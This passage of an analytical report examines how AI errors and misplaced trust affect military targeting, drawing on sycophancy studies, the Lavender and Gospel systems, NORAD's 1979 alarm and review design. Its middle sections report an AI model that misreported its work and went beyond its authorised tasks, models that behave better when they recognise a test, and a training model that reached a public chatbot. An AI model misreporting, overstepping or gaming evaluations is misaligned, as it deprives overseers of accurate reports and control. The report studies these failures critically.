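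*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three leading models by disputing their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way in 58 per cent of cases, changing to a correct answer in 44 per cent and a wrong one in 15 per cent (figures are rounded). *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Participants also trusted the flattering answers more. Neither study covered intelligence work, and the models in *SycEval* date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for a current military system. But if officers also prefer a model that agrees with them, their feedback will not correct its tendency to do so.

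### Models that misreport their own work

A model might also mislead its user to further an aim of its own, meaning a stable tendency to bring about some result, such as finishing a task or scoring well. An aim in this sense does not require feelings or wishes.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model gave up less easily on hard tasks,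 but that this persistence made it more likely to overstep.

In a headquarters, that kind of misreporting could pass for thorough research. Suppose an officer asks an agent to check five databases for signs of civilians before a strike. Three show none and two do not respond, but the agent reports that it checked all five and found nothing. The officer now believes that five sources support the strike, not three, and she would have to read the agent's log to discover the error.

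It is unclear from these reports whether GPT-6.1 Astra was pursuing a goal. Training that rewards a finished-looking report could produce the same behaviour without one. The reports include no error rate from OpenAI, and the model was never released to the public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will look for the root cause and reuse the same base model, so it is assuming that further training can remove the fault.

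### When a model can recognise a test

Developers found GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour by testing it. Testing is less reliable if a model can tell a test from real use and behaves better when tested.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from its user. The rate of such actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that doing so itself reduced covert actions. In one experimental training run, the rate of such reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

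Suppose a model misleads its user in 10 per cent of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of

10% × (1 − *q*).

If the model recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, the testers measure a rate of 7.9 per cent, which is close to the true rate. If it recognises 95 per cent, they measure 0.5 per cent, so the model looks twenty times safer than it is. The testers cannot correct their figure without knowing *q*, the share of tests the model recognises. Counting how often the model writes about being tested gives only a rough estimate of *q*, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

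According to Lin's order, the military evaluates a new Claude model by writing prompts that mimic real uses and comparing the answers with baselines and human responses. These tests can show how often the model gets facts wrong when it is trying to answer well. They are much weaker evidence that the model will not mislead its users, because it may be able to tell an exercise from a war, for example by the place names or the dates on messages. An ordinary image classifier does not have this problem in the same way, because it labels pictures without reasoning about why it is being shown them.

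Monitoring a model in real use avoids this weakness but may be too slow. On 20 September 2026, a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to be offline during training, found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A headquarters may approve several strikes in that time.

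### What each explanation predicts

The court rulings, the reports on the Army's memo and OpenAI's disclosures contain no confirmed case of a supplier, an insider or a model deliberately manipulating a fielded military system. This is only weak evidence that no such manipulation has happened, because armed forces classify their investigations and a system without activity logs may leave no evidence to examine. If investigators did find suspicious false outputs, the pattern in them could help identify the cause.

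| Cause | Whom the errors favour | When they appear | What would make them change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier or insider | A particular company, person or state | After an update, under a trigger or when one account has been active | Using another supplier's model, or removing the account's access |
| The model's own aim | Nobody outside; the errors make its work look complete or successful | More often when it appears that nobody is checking, and for civilian customers too | Convincing the model that it is in a test |
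| Invention or flattery | Nobody consistently, or whoever asked the question | Where sources are thin or the question is leading | Asking the question neutrally or supplying better sources |

Investigators would need many cases to use this table, because a single wrong summary of one building fits every row. A careful insider could also make his changes look like invention by choosing subjects with few sources. A change of model is also ambiguous, because a new version can introduce accidental errors as well as deliberate ones. The easiest test is to ask the colonel's question again in neutral words. If the answer changes, flattery is the more likely explanation. If the answer is still false, investigators still have to check the sources, the access records and the model.

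## Human approval and independent confirmation as checks

Armed forces may never find out whether an enemy, a supplier or an old record made an output false. Whatever the cause, they rely on the person who approves the decision to catch it. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, says he is confident that a human is in the loop during US strikes. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told the same committee in written testimony that the Maven team had built tools that "amplify human judgment" (Stanley, 2026).

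An officer's approval makes a system safe only if four things are true:

1. She has time to check the output.
2. She has information beyond the output.
3. She can recognise a false output.
4. She is free to refuse it.

All four conditions have to hold in the same case. An officer with an hour but only the platform's summary has nothing to check it against, and one with a fresh drone image but only 20 seconds cannot study it. If reviewers have enough time to check only 30 per cent of the false outputs, they will catch at most about 30 per cent of them, however skilled they are.

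Kahn argues that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, and that requiring one can add to the load on people already under stress. ARI, an American advocacy group, has similar worries but reaches a different conclusion. Its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks Congress to require that a person approve every target, with enough time and information for genuine judgement. That wording covers the first two conditions, which are easier to specify in law than the other two.

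### Minutes per target

A hypothetical headquarters with 20 reviewers, each working 12 hours a day, has 14,400 minutes of review time a day. If one person reviews each target and nobody takes breaks, that allows 14.4 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and just under 3 minutes at 5,000. If two people have to review each target, the times fall to about 7 minutes and a minute and a half.

If checking the evidence behind a target took an hour, the 20 reviewers could check 240 targets a day, which is 24 per cent of 1,000 targets but less than 5 per cent of 5,000. They would therefore have to choose which targets to check. If they chose the ones with low confidence scores, they would hardly ever check a false output with a high score.

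An average review time can also make review look worse than it is. Some targets, such as a rocket launcher that is firing, need only a few seconds of review. Staff may have studied a fixed site for months before it appears on the day's list. A faster process does not necessarily mean less checking. US Central Command has said that AI cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds, according to Manson's interview with Tech Policy Press. If the software saved that time by gathering files, staff could still check them as before.

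Reviewers may also stop using the time they have. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had picked them. His growing trust may have been reasonable if most of the targets were good. But anyone who later saw that he had accepted a target could easily have assumed he had examined it.

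Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how long reviews take.

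### Information, recognition and refusal

More time to review an output helps only if the officer can use it to check other sources. If an old database entry still lists a town clinic as a depot, an officer who reads only the target folder will conclude that the building is a depot, whether she spends three minutes or three hours on it. To find the error, she needs a recent photograph, a local map or somebody who has been there. Without such evidence, her approval shows only that the folder is complete and consistent.

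A false output is harder to recognise when it resembles a true one. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter in which Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons cite a public report about US Special Operations Command Pacific. According to that report, the command distributed intelligence that may have contained facts invented by AI, and the military aborted an operation to intercept a target because of it. The senators released nothing that independently confirms this.

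Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that human review worked. The command had already sent out the intelligence, so whoever approved it either missed the error or did not look for one. The senators did not say how the error was discovered. An officer may have questioned the intelligence, or a crew may have arrived and found nothing there.

An officer's freedom to refuse a target depends partly on rank and procedure. An officer with full authority to refuse may still be discouraged from doing so, for example if accepting takes one click while rejecting requires a written explanation to a superior who wants the list finished. The commanders who approved the Minab strike reportedly had both the authority to refuse and warnings that the intelligence was old.

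A system's designers may even regard human review as the problem the system should solve. A 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets, quotes a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to the copy on the AI Incident Database, he wanted a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding targets and deciding whether to approve them. If commanders treat approval as a bottleneck, they are likely to measure reviewers by how many targets they clear.

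An army could use rejection rates to test whether its reviewers catch errors. Reviewers cannot have caught more false outputs than the number of outputs they rejected. If 10 per cent of a system's outputs are false and reviewers reject 2 per cent of all outputs, then at least 8 per cent of all outputs are false but approved. An outside investigator could calculate this from those two rates alone.

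### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed public claims about rushed approval concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) points analysts to buildings and other objects that may be connected to armed groups, and Lavender does the same for people. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) takes its title from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and the machine produced 100 in one day in May 2021. He was counting proposed targets, not strikes.

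Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. They said an internal assessment had found that about one identification in ten was wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

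At 20 seconds a name, one officer working 12-hour shifts could go through all 37,000 names in 17 days, compared with 740 days at 14.4 minutes a name. The officers did not say that anyone had reviewed the whole list, and nobody outside the military has audited the one-in-ten error rate. If that rate held for the entire list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Officers who knew the rate and still spent only 20 seconds on each name would have been accepting those errors.

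A reviewer might spot a mistake in twenty seconds if the file contained something that contradicted the label. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* summarises a Human Rights Watch analysis, which found that Israeli military publications described ways of linking people to armed groups through social contacts, shared chat groups, or frequent changes of phone or address. People who have fled their homes also change phones and addresses. A reviewer who saw only these patterns would know the reasons for the label but have nothing to test them against. Human Rights Watch cautioned that it did not have full access to Lavender's inputs.

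The Israeli military disputes this account. In June 2024, it said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that being listed in it did not make a person a lawful target. It also said that analysts had to examine the Gospel's suggestions independently and obtain an authorised officer's approval. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports a similar argument by the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that the tools contribute only to a very preliminary part of the process, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room".

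*NAZA*, a documentary based on anonymous testimony from 24 Israeli military and intelligence personnel, revived the dispute. JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* reports the military's response that the interviewees usually knew only the early intelligence stages. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, a military source says that after the intelligence work, different people plan the strike, lawyers review both the intelligence and the plan, and a commander approves the strike, rejects it or sends it back. According to the source, new information can still stop a strike after it is approved.

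Much of both accounts could be true. The officer who described the 20-second review was talking about one stage, and planners and lawyers may have spent far longer on the same strike. Their work could correct a poor choice of bomb or an underestimate of civilian deaths. It would correct a mistaken identity only if one of them rechecked the evidence of who the man was. If they all accepted the analyst's identification, the error would pass through every later stage. The military's source says that lawyers review the intelligence, but not how often they have rejected an identification.

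The accounts conflict most directly on how much authority Lavender had in practice. According to TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*, the investigation found that the military treated Lavender's outputs almost as human decisions. The military says inclusion in the database never identified anyone as a target. The officers were anonymous and saw only part of the process, while the military has an obvious interest in having its account believed and has not released the records. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems. The 20-second and one-in-ten figures are therefore serious allegations by people who say they did the work, and should not be used as measurements of the whole system.

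### Two sources that share an error

A reviewer who lacks the time or skill to judge an output can check whether another source supports it. How much this helps depends on whether that source could contain the same error.

Suppose that two sources each give the wrong answer in 5 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.05). Now suppose that both draw on the same upstream record, and that faults in that record cause four-fifths of each source's errors. Faults in the record then make both sources wrong at once in 4 per cent of cases (four-fifths of 5 per cent). Separate errors that happen to occur in the same case add only about 0.01 per cent.

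| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources right | about 902 | about 940 |
| Sources disagree | 95 | about 20 |
| Both sources wrong | 2 or 3 | about 40 |

If an officer who relies on one source is misled 50 times in 1,000, acting only when two independent sources agree would reduce that to two or three times. But if both sources draw on the same record, she would still be misled about 40 times, only a fifth fewer than with one source, although she would probably feel much safer.

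Each disagreement between two sources gives staff a reason to investigate. The middle row shows 95 disagreements for the independent pair and 20 for the pair that shares a record. A headquarters that judges its sources by how well they agree could therefore mistake the second pair for the more dependable one. When two supposedly separate sources almost never disagree, although each is known to make mistakes, staff should suspect that they have a common origin.

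In July 2026, a bipartisan group in the US House proposed the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. The bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after becoming law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence systems would be exempt.

A non-AI source is not necessarily an independent one. The Pentagon's old target database, which is not AI, would have confirmed that the school in Minab was a military site. An AI image classifier run on a new satellite photograph could have contradicted the database because it does not rely on it. A rule requiring a non-AI source would still help against facts that a language model had invented, because a human-written record probably would not contain the same invention. To cover inherited errors, the rule would also have to require checking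 where the second source got its information.

An enemy can also cause both sources to be wrong at once. With the dummy launchers and invented residents, the drone image and the posts come from unconnected systems, but the same person is behind both. The 0.25 per cent figure applies only if nobody is coordinating the errors. Independent confirmation still makes deception harder, because the enemy has to fool both sources and keep the two stories consistent. It works best when the second source is one the enemy cannot easily reach or did not expect anyone to consult.

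### One record, several reports

Intelligence staff call it circular reporting when a claim comes back to them as apparent confirmation of itself. It happened long before AI, for example when two agencies unknowingly paid the same informant. Software can make it faster and harder to notice.

On a shared platform, an analyst may see a depot symbol on the map and the word "depot" in the target folder and in a written summary. All three come from one database entry, but the screen may not show this.

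When language models write reports that other models read, a single claim can appear to have several sources. On Monday, a model reads the old entry and writes a report that calls the clinic an active depot. On Tuesday, a model at another headquarters condenses that report into a regional summary. On Wednesday, an analyst asks her AI assistant whether anything supports the entry. The assistant finds the report and the summary and answers that multiple sources indicate a depot. She marks the entry as confirmed. Because it now carries Wednesday's date, it would no longer trigger the kind of warning about old records that commanders reportedly received before the Minab strike.

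Nobody in this sequence has lied or been especially careless. A human author might have remembered where Monday's claim came from, and a colleague could have called to ask. Copied wording can also reveal that a claim has been repeated, but a language model rephrases its source text, so Monday's report and Tuesday's summary may share no sentences.

Asking a second language model to confirm an answer offers limited protection. If it reads the same documents, it will probably find the same false claim in them. Different models may also share weaknesses. In the prompt-injection contest, attacks that beat one model often worked on the others.

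The analyst could protect herself by tracing each report to the person or sensor that observed the building, and counting those observations instead of the reports. In the example she would find one observation, from the years when the building really was a depot. She could also ask whether the second source would still identify the building as a depot without the database entry. Both tests work only if the reports cite their sources, which summaries often omit to save space.

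### The NORAD alarm of 1979

A false alarm at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, shows that independent confirmation can help even when there is very little time. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at the command post of the US bomber and missile force showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighter aircraft took off.

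The reported attack was a training scenario that had entered the live warning system, and the computer sent it to the command posts as if it were real. An officer who telephoned another command post to check would have heard about the same attack, because both posts' screens showed the output of the same computer.

The officers instead checked the satellites that detect the heat of rocket launches and the radars that detect missiles in flight. None had picked up an attack, and within minutes the officers concluded that the alarm was false. The sensors did not use the training scenario, so they could not repeat its error. The officers therefore had information from outside their screens, and they were free to reject what the screens showed.

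The check was quick because the military had already built the sensors, kept them running and given officers a way to consult them separately from the combined picture. A short review time matters less if someone has already prepared a test that takes only a few minutes. A target board could prepare a similar test by keeping a current list of schools and hospitals from outside sources, so that a reviewer could check a building against it in seconds.

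Confirming what a building is used for is harder than confirming that there is no large missile attack. The satellites or the radars would almost certainly have detected such an attack, so the lack of any detection was strong evidence that there was none. A satellite photograph with no children in it is weak evidence that a building is not a school, since the satellite may have passed over on a holiday. Before treating a lack of contrary evidence from a second source as confirmation, a reviewer has to ask how likely that source was to reveal an error in the output if there were one.

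The independent sensors showed that the alarm was false. They would have been less useful against an enemy who could deceive both. The Soviet Union also had no reason to want a false warning that might provoke a nuclear strike on itself, whereas an enemy in Gaza or Iran might gain from provoking a strike on a clinic.

### Whether people do better without the software

None of these failures proves that people would choose targets better without AI. People gave the *Vincennes*' captain false reports about an airliner, and analysts with old maps mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for an arms agency. Human reviewers also tire, and some may want revenge.

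Testimony from Gaza describes human judgements that sound as crude as anything alleged about Lavender. Common Dreams' *Post-10/7 Rules Allowed Hundreds of Civilian Deaths to Kill Single Hamas Member* relays interviews Yaniv Kubovich conducted for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. One veteran said that reservists with no intelligence background had joined the search for targets, and that anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook became a target. If he is right, giving the same people more time would not have helped much unless the army had also trained them and changed the criteria.

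Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises an Israeli opinion piece in which Amy Neustein argues that people have biases too and that the critics ignore time pressure. She believes that if Israel had relied only on human checks, it would have had more difficulty identifying individual targets and might have used less precise methods. It is fair to compare the two methods, but the piece gives no measured error rate for either. It also treats the deadline and the number of targets as fixed, although commanders can change both.

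Software may make it easier for a grieving person to act. One of the officers who described Lavender said that everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier." A system that chooses names without anger could therefore also remove some of the reluctance that might have led an officer to check a name again.

The argument that AI frees time for checking is stronger. Kahn expects that software could take over technical detail and leave people more time for larger questions, including whether a strike is lawful. How that time gets used depends on how many targets commanders ask for. Suppose the same 20 reviewers used to handle 200 targets a day, spending 60 minutes assembling each file and 12 minutes checking it, and new software cuts assembly to 6 minutes.

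| Targets a day | Assembly per target | Checking per target |
|---|---|---|
| 200, without the software | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 200, with the software | 6 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 800, with the software | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1,000, with the software | 6 minutes | 8.4 minutes |

The headquarters can spend more than five times as long checking each target, or it can quadruple the number of targets to 800 and check each one for as long as before. If it handles more than 800, it spends less time checking each target than it did without the software. Supporters who cite the time saved and critics who cite the shorter checks may therefore be describing the same headquarters.

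To find out whether human approval catches false targets, an army would need to record how long reviewers spend on each target, what evidence they consult besides the AI's output, and how often they reject a target. It could then compare the rejections with an independently established error rate. If reviewers consulted other evidence and rejected most of the false targets, the results would support Wittman's confidence. They would support the officer who called himself a stamp if reviewers spent seconds on each target and rejected far fewer than were false.

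Testing whether AI improves decisions is a separate matter and would require a comparison with people working alone. Researchers could give matched teams the same old cases, whose outcomes investigators have since established, and let only some teams use the software. All teams would need the same deadline. The researchers would have to count false approvals both per target and in total, because teams with the software might approve many more targets.

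The Pentagon may not be collecting the records needed for the first of these tests. KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so monitoring plans may change before soldiers use the systems.

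## Design, testing and training against misplaced trust

A reviewer who sees only an output has nothing to check it against. Designers can put more evidence on her screen or change the order in which she sees it. Testers can look for failures before an enemy finds them, and trainers can prepare her for the failures that remain. Much of the evidence on these measures comes from laboratories, hospitals and airports, because researchers have rarely tried them inside a working headquarters.

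### The source and age of a claim

A platform could label every claim with its source and the date of the observation behind it. In the example of the clinic that used to be a depot, the map symbol, the target folder and the written summary would all read "depot, one report, more than three years old". The reviewer could then see that the record was old and that all three mentions came from the same report.

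A warning of this kind reportedly existed at Minab but did not help. Aydogan quotes one of CNN's sources as saying, "It was obviously old info." Commanders could approve targets without resolving the problem that the alerts flagged. A stricter platform would block approval of a fixed target until someone entered a newer observation or a named commander signed a waiver. A commander in a hurry could still sign hundreds of waivers, but investigators would know who had accepted the risk.

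Designers also have to decide which dates a record shows. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the Minab school "continued to be revalidated" as a target after an analyst had raised concerns in 2019. If each revalidation gives a record a new date, a ten-year-old observation can look like last month's. The platform should therefore show when somebody last observed how people used the building, separately from when somebody last reviewed the file. Moving old records into a newer database such as MARS does not solve this. Straight Arrow News reported that some of the outdated intelligence came from MARS.

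Such labels offer less protection against deception. Posts by invented residents have genuine, recent dates, and an insider who can change a record may also be able to change its stated source.

### Comparison with maps and no-strike lists

Flagging records by age alone picks out too many. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 fixed targets, 600 records are old and 12 of those 600 buildings have since become civilian. All 600 are flagged, although 98 per cent of them have not become civilian. If software also compares each site with public maps, it might find conflicts at 40 sites, including 9 of the 12. Reviewers can study 40 files properly, but the map comparison misses the other three civilian buildings, which remain on the list.

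The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for such a cross-check against services like Google Maps, with people reviewing the anomalies. That check might well have found the Minab school, which appeared in public business listings. Software could also compare old and new satellite images of every fixed target. Albergotti writes that reviewers commonly request that comparison only after they notice something odd, and that the military's AI is mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets.

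Almost anyone can edit some public maps. In *When maps lie*, Shafaq News reports that somebody renamed a school in Kirkuk, Iraq, "Iranian Consulate" on Google Maps, and parents rushed to collect their children. A student elsewhere renamed his own school "American Military Base". Security specialists told the outlet that armed forces do not choose targets from public maps, so the false labels had no military value. The labels would have some value if armed forces began using those maps as a check.

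The effect of a false map label depends on whether it marks a civilian site as military or a military site as civilian. If somebody labels a school as a base, the map matches an outdated military record and the software finds no conflict. If an enemy labels his depots as schools, the software finds many conflicts and reviewers may start to ignore them. A sensible rule is to check every site that the map labels as civilian and never to treat a military label as confirmation. Comparing the map with dated copies from before the war would also help, because 30 schools all added last week would look suspicious.

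Images need similar precautions. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site that was hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of trees. Images from other providers showed the buildings. *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen* (anlen and Gregory, 2026) describes a forgery from the Iran war that was harder to detect. Forgers added AI-generated destruction to genuine Google Earth imagery of a US naval base in Bahrain. The surrounding geography was real, so matching the picture to a map would not have exposed the forgery.

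Checking targets against a no-strike list is only as reliable as the list itself. A former Pentagon staff member told TribLive that colleagues knew the lists were out of date and that work to update them stopped after Hegseth's cuts. Central Command's spokesman denied that only one person remained on its civilian-harm mission but gave no details.

### Palantir's re-review functions

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg quoted the person in a story that the Los Angeles Times published. The person also said the work had already caught some anomalies.

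That is plausible, but it is little to rely on. The person did not say how many anomalies there were, whether any involved a civilian building, or how many false targets the functions had missed. It is unclear whether the functions use anything outside the military's own databases. If they use only the record that misclassified the school, they could detect that the record is old but might find no contradiction in it.

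The new functions could also make reviewers less careful. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before it could, and now they have more reason to. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that people may check less if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything".

Suppose reviewers working alone catch 50 per cent of false targets, and a new checking tool catches 40 per cent. If the reviewers still catch half of what the tool misses, 30 per cent of false targets pass. If they relax and catch just 10 per cent of what it misses, 54 per cent pass, which is worse than having no tool. The tool helps only if reviewers catch more than about 17 per cent of what it misses. Even careful reviewers may fall below that level, because the tool will tend to leave them the harder errors.

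A machine check is still useful if its users know what it covers. The screen could list the sources the tool consulted, those it could not reach and the date of each, instead of showing a green tick. Palantir or the Pentagon could also test the checking functions on several hundred closed cases, including the Minab record as it stood before the strike, and publish how many false targets and how many sound ones they flagged.

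### Judging first, confidence and reasons

A reviewer can keep her judgement independent by recording it before she sees the system's answer. For example, she looks at a picture, enters "truck, purpose unknown", and then sees the system's label, "rocket truck". This addresses errors of commission, because she has to notice the disagreement before she can accept the label.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so they relied on it less but were no more selective about when. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had better results in *To Trust or to Think*, where people chose food substitutions with an AI's help. Designs that made people think before accepting advice, including one that asked for their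 own answer first, reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an army that chooses software by user satisfaction might reject them.

Having analysts form their own view before they see the software's output takes time. It also cannot correct a flawed ranking, because no analyst can assess 4,000 buildings before the software selects 40. An analyst could, however, assess a random sample of the buildings it did not select each day, which would give the headquarters some idea of what the ranking leaves out.

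Displaying a confidence score is easier but less promising, because a wrong label can have a high score. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that tools to warn operators when an output is more likely to be wrong generally do not exist yet. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in a 2020 experiment that scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability, but did not make their joint decisions with the AI more accurate. They suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. An officer who learns that a label is doubtful still needs another picture or source to determine whether it is correct.

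Explaining an AI's answers can increase misplaced trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

An explanation's effect on over-reliance depends on whether it makes the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used mazes to vary the difficulty of checking. Over-reliance fell when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to verify. In a target folder, a paragraph on why a building "fits the pattern of a military depot" gives the reviewer little to check. A link to the original report and the dated photograph lets her see, for example, that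 the trucks in the photograph carry no markings.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require suppliers to provide human-readable records of a model's reasoning and to declare any limits on how far people can interpret them. These records would help investigators after an error, but they would be less useful for catching errors beforehand, because the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer and few reviewers would have time to read it.

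### Seeding false targets to measure the catch rate

A headquarters can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some itself. Airport software similarly inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. In a headquarters, a small separate team would write and track false target files, and the platform would have to remove every one before it reached a weapon crew.

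Suppose the team hides 20 false targets among 1,000, and reviewers catch 12, or 60 per cent. With only 20 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 36 and 81 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The commander needs several such rounds to distinguish a catch rate of 60 per cent from one of 70.

She can already estimate how many ordinary errors get through. Suppose reviewers also rejected some of the 980 real outputs, and investigators later confirm that 18 of these were false. If those 18 are 60 per cent of all the false outputs, there were 30 in total and reviewers missed 12. The ends of the range give between 4 and 32 missed errors. This is more than most headquarters appear to know, but the estimate assumes that the seeded errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones.

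That assumption is least likely to hold for errors designed by an enemy. The 60 per cent might break down as follows.

| Seeded false targets | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as a barn labelled as a tank | 12 | 11 |
| Plausible, such as a clinic with military trucks outside | 8 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 12 |

An enemy has no reason to plant barns. If he plants ten targets like those in the second row, about nine will pass, but a commander relying on the overall figure would expect four. He may also use a trick the seeding team never thought of, in which case neither row applies. Even a 60 per cent catch rate would be poor protection against an enemy who needs only one false target to pass. If he plants five and reviewers have an independent 60 per cent chance of catching each, they will catch all five only about 8 per cent of the time.

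Airport screening has had a related problem. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. American airports already used seeded images at the time. The tests covered searches of people as well as bags, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the testers could choose where to hide things, as a real attacker would.

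Seeding can also improve vigilance. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Planted errors make false outputs less rare, so reviewers may stay more alert. A catch rate measured during seeding may therefore overstate how many errors reviewers catch without it. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted files, perhaps because they have no edit history, which would raise the measured rate without helping them catch real errors.

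### Field trials, red teams and monitoring

In operational testing, ordinary users try a system in conditions close to combat. This is meant to find failures that clean test data hide, such as the errors a classifier trained on sharp images makes on blurred ones. The Pentagon's test office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and the Pentagon followed it with a guidebook on earlier stages of testing in February 2025. The defence act for fiscal 2026 also set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime, because the military already uses these systems.

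The Pentagon has also cut the office that oversees operational testing, which Congress created in 1983 to check weapons independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. MIT Technology Review reported that this roughly halved a staff of 94. Hegseth said the office did redundant work and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but there are now fewer independent people to notice when a test was too easy, while the number of AI projects is growing.

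Armed forces can also test AI systems against an active opponent. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. Its researchers built defences and public tools, including a test bed for running known attacks on a developer's own models and a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patterns in real scenes. Armed forces can use these tools to repeat the same attack on each new version of a classifier. The tools are less useful for finding attacks that nobody has described, and they do not address outdated database entries.

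A newer DARPA programme, SABER, aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to make a system fail. It combines physical tricks, cyber attacks, electronic warfare and attacks on the model, which is closer to how an enemy would work than testing each separately. But DARPA's description focuses on autonomous ground and air vehicles. A language model that summarises captured documents needs a different red team, one that writes false documents and checks whether their claims reach the commander's briefing.

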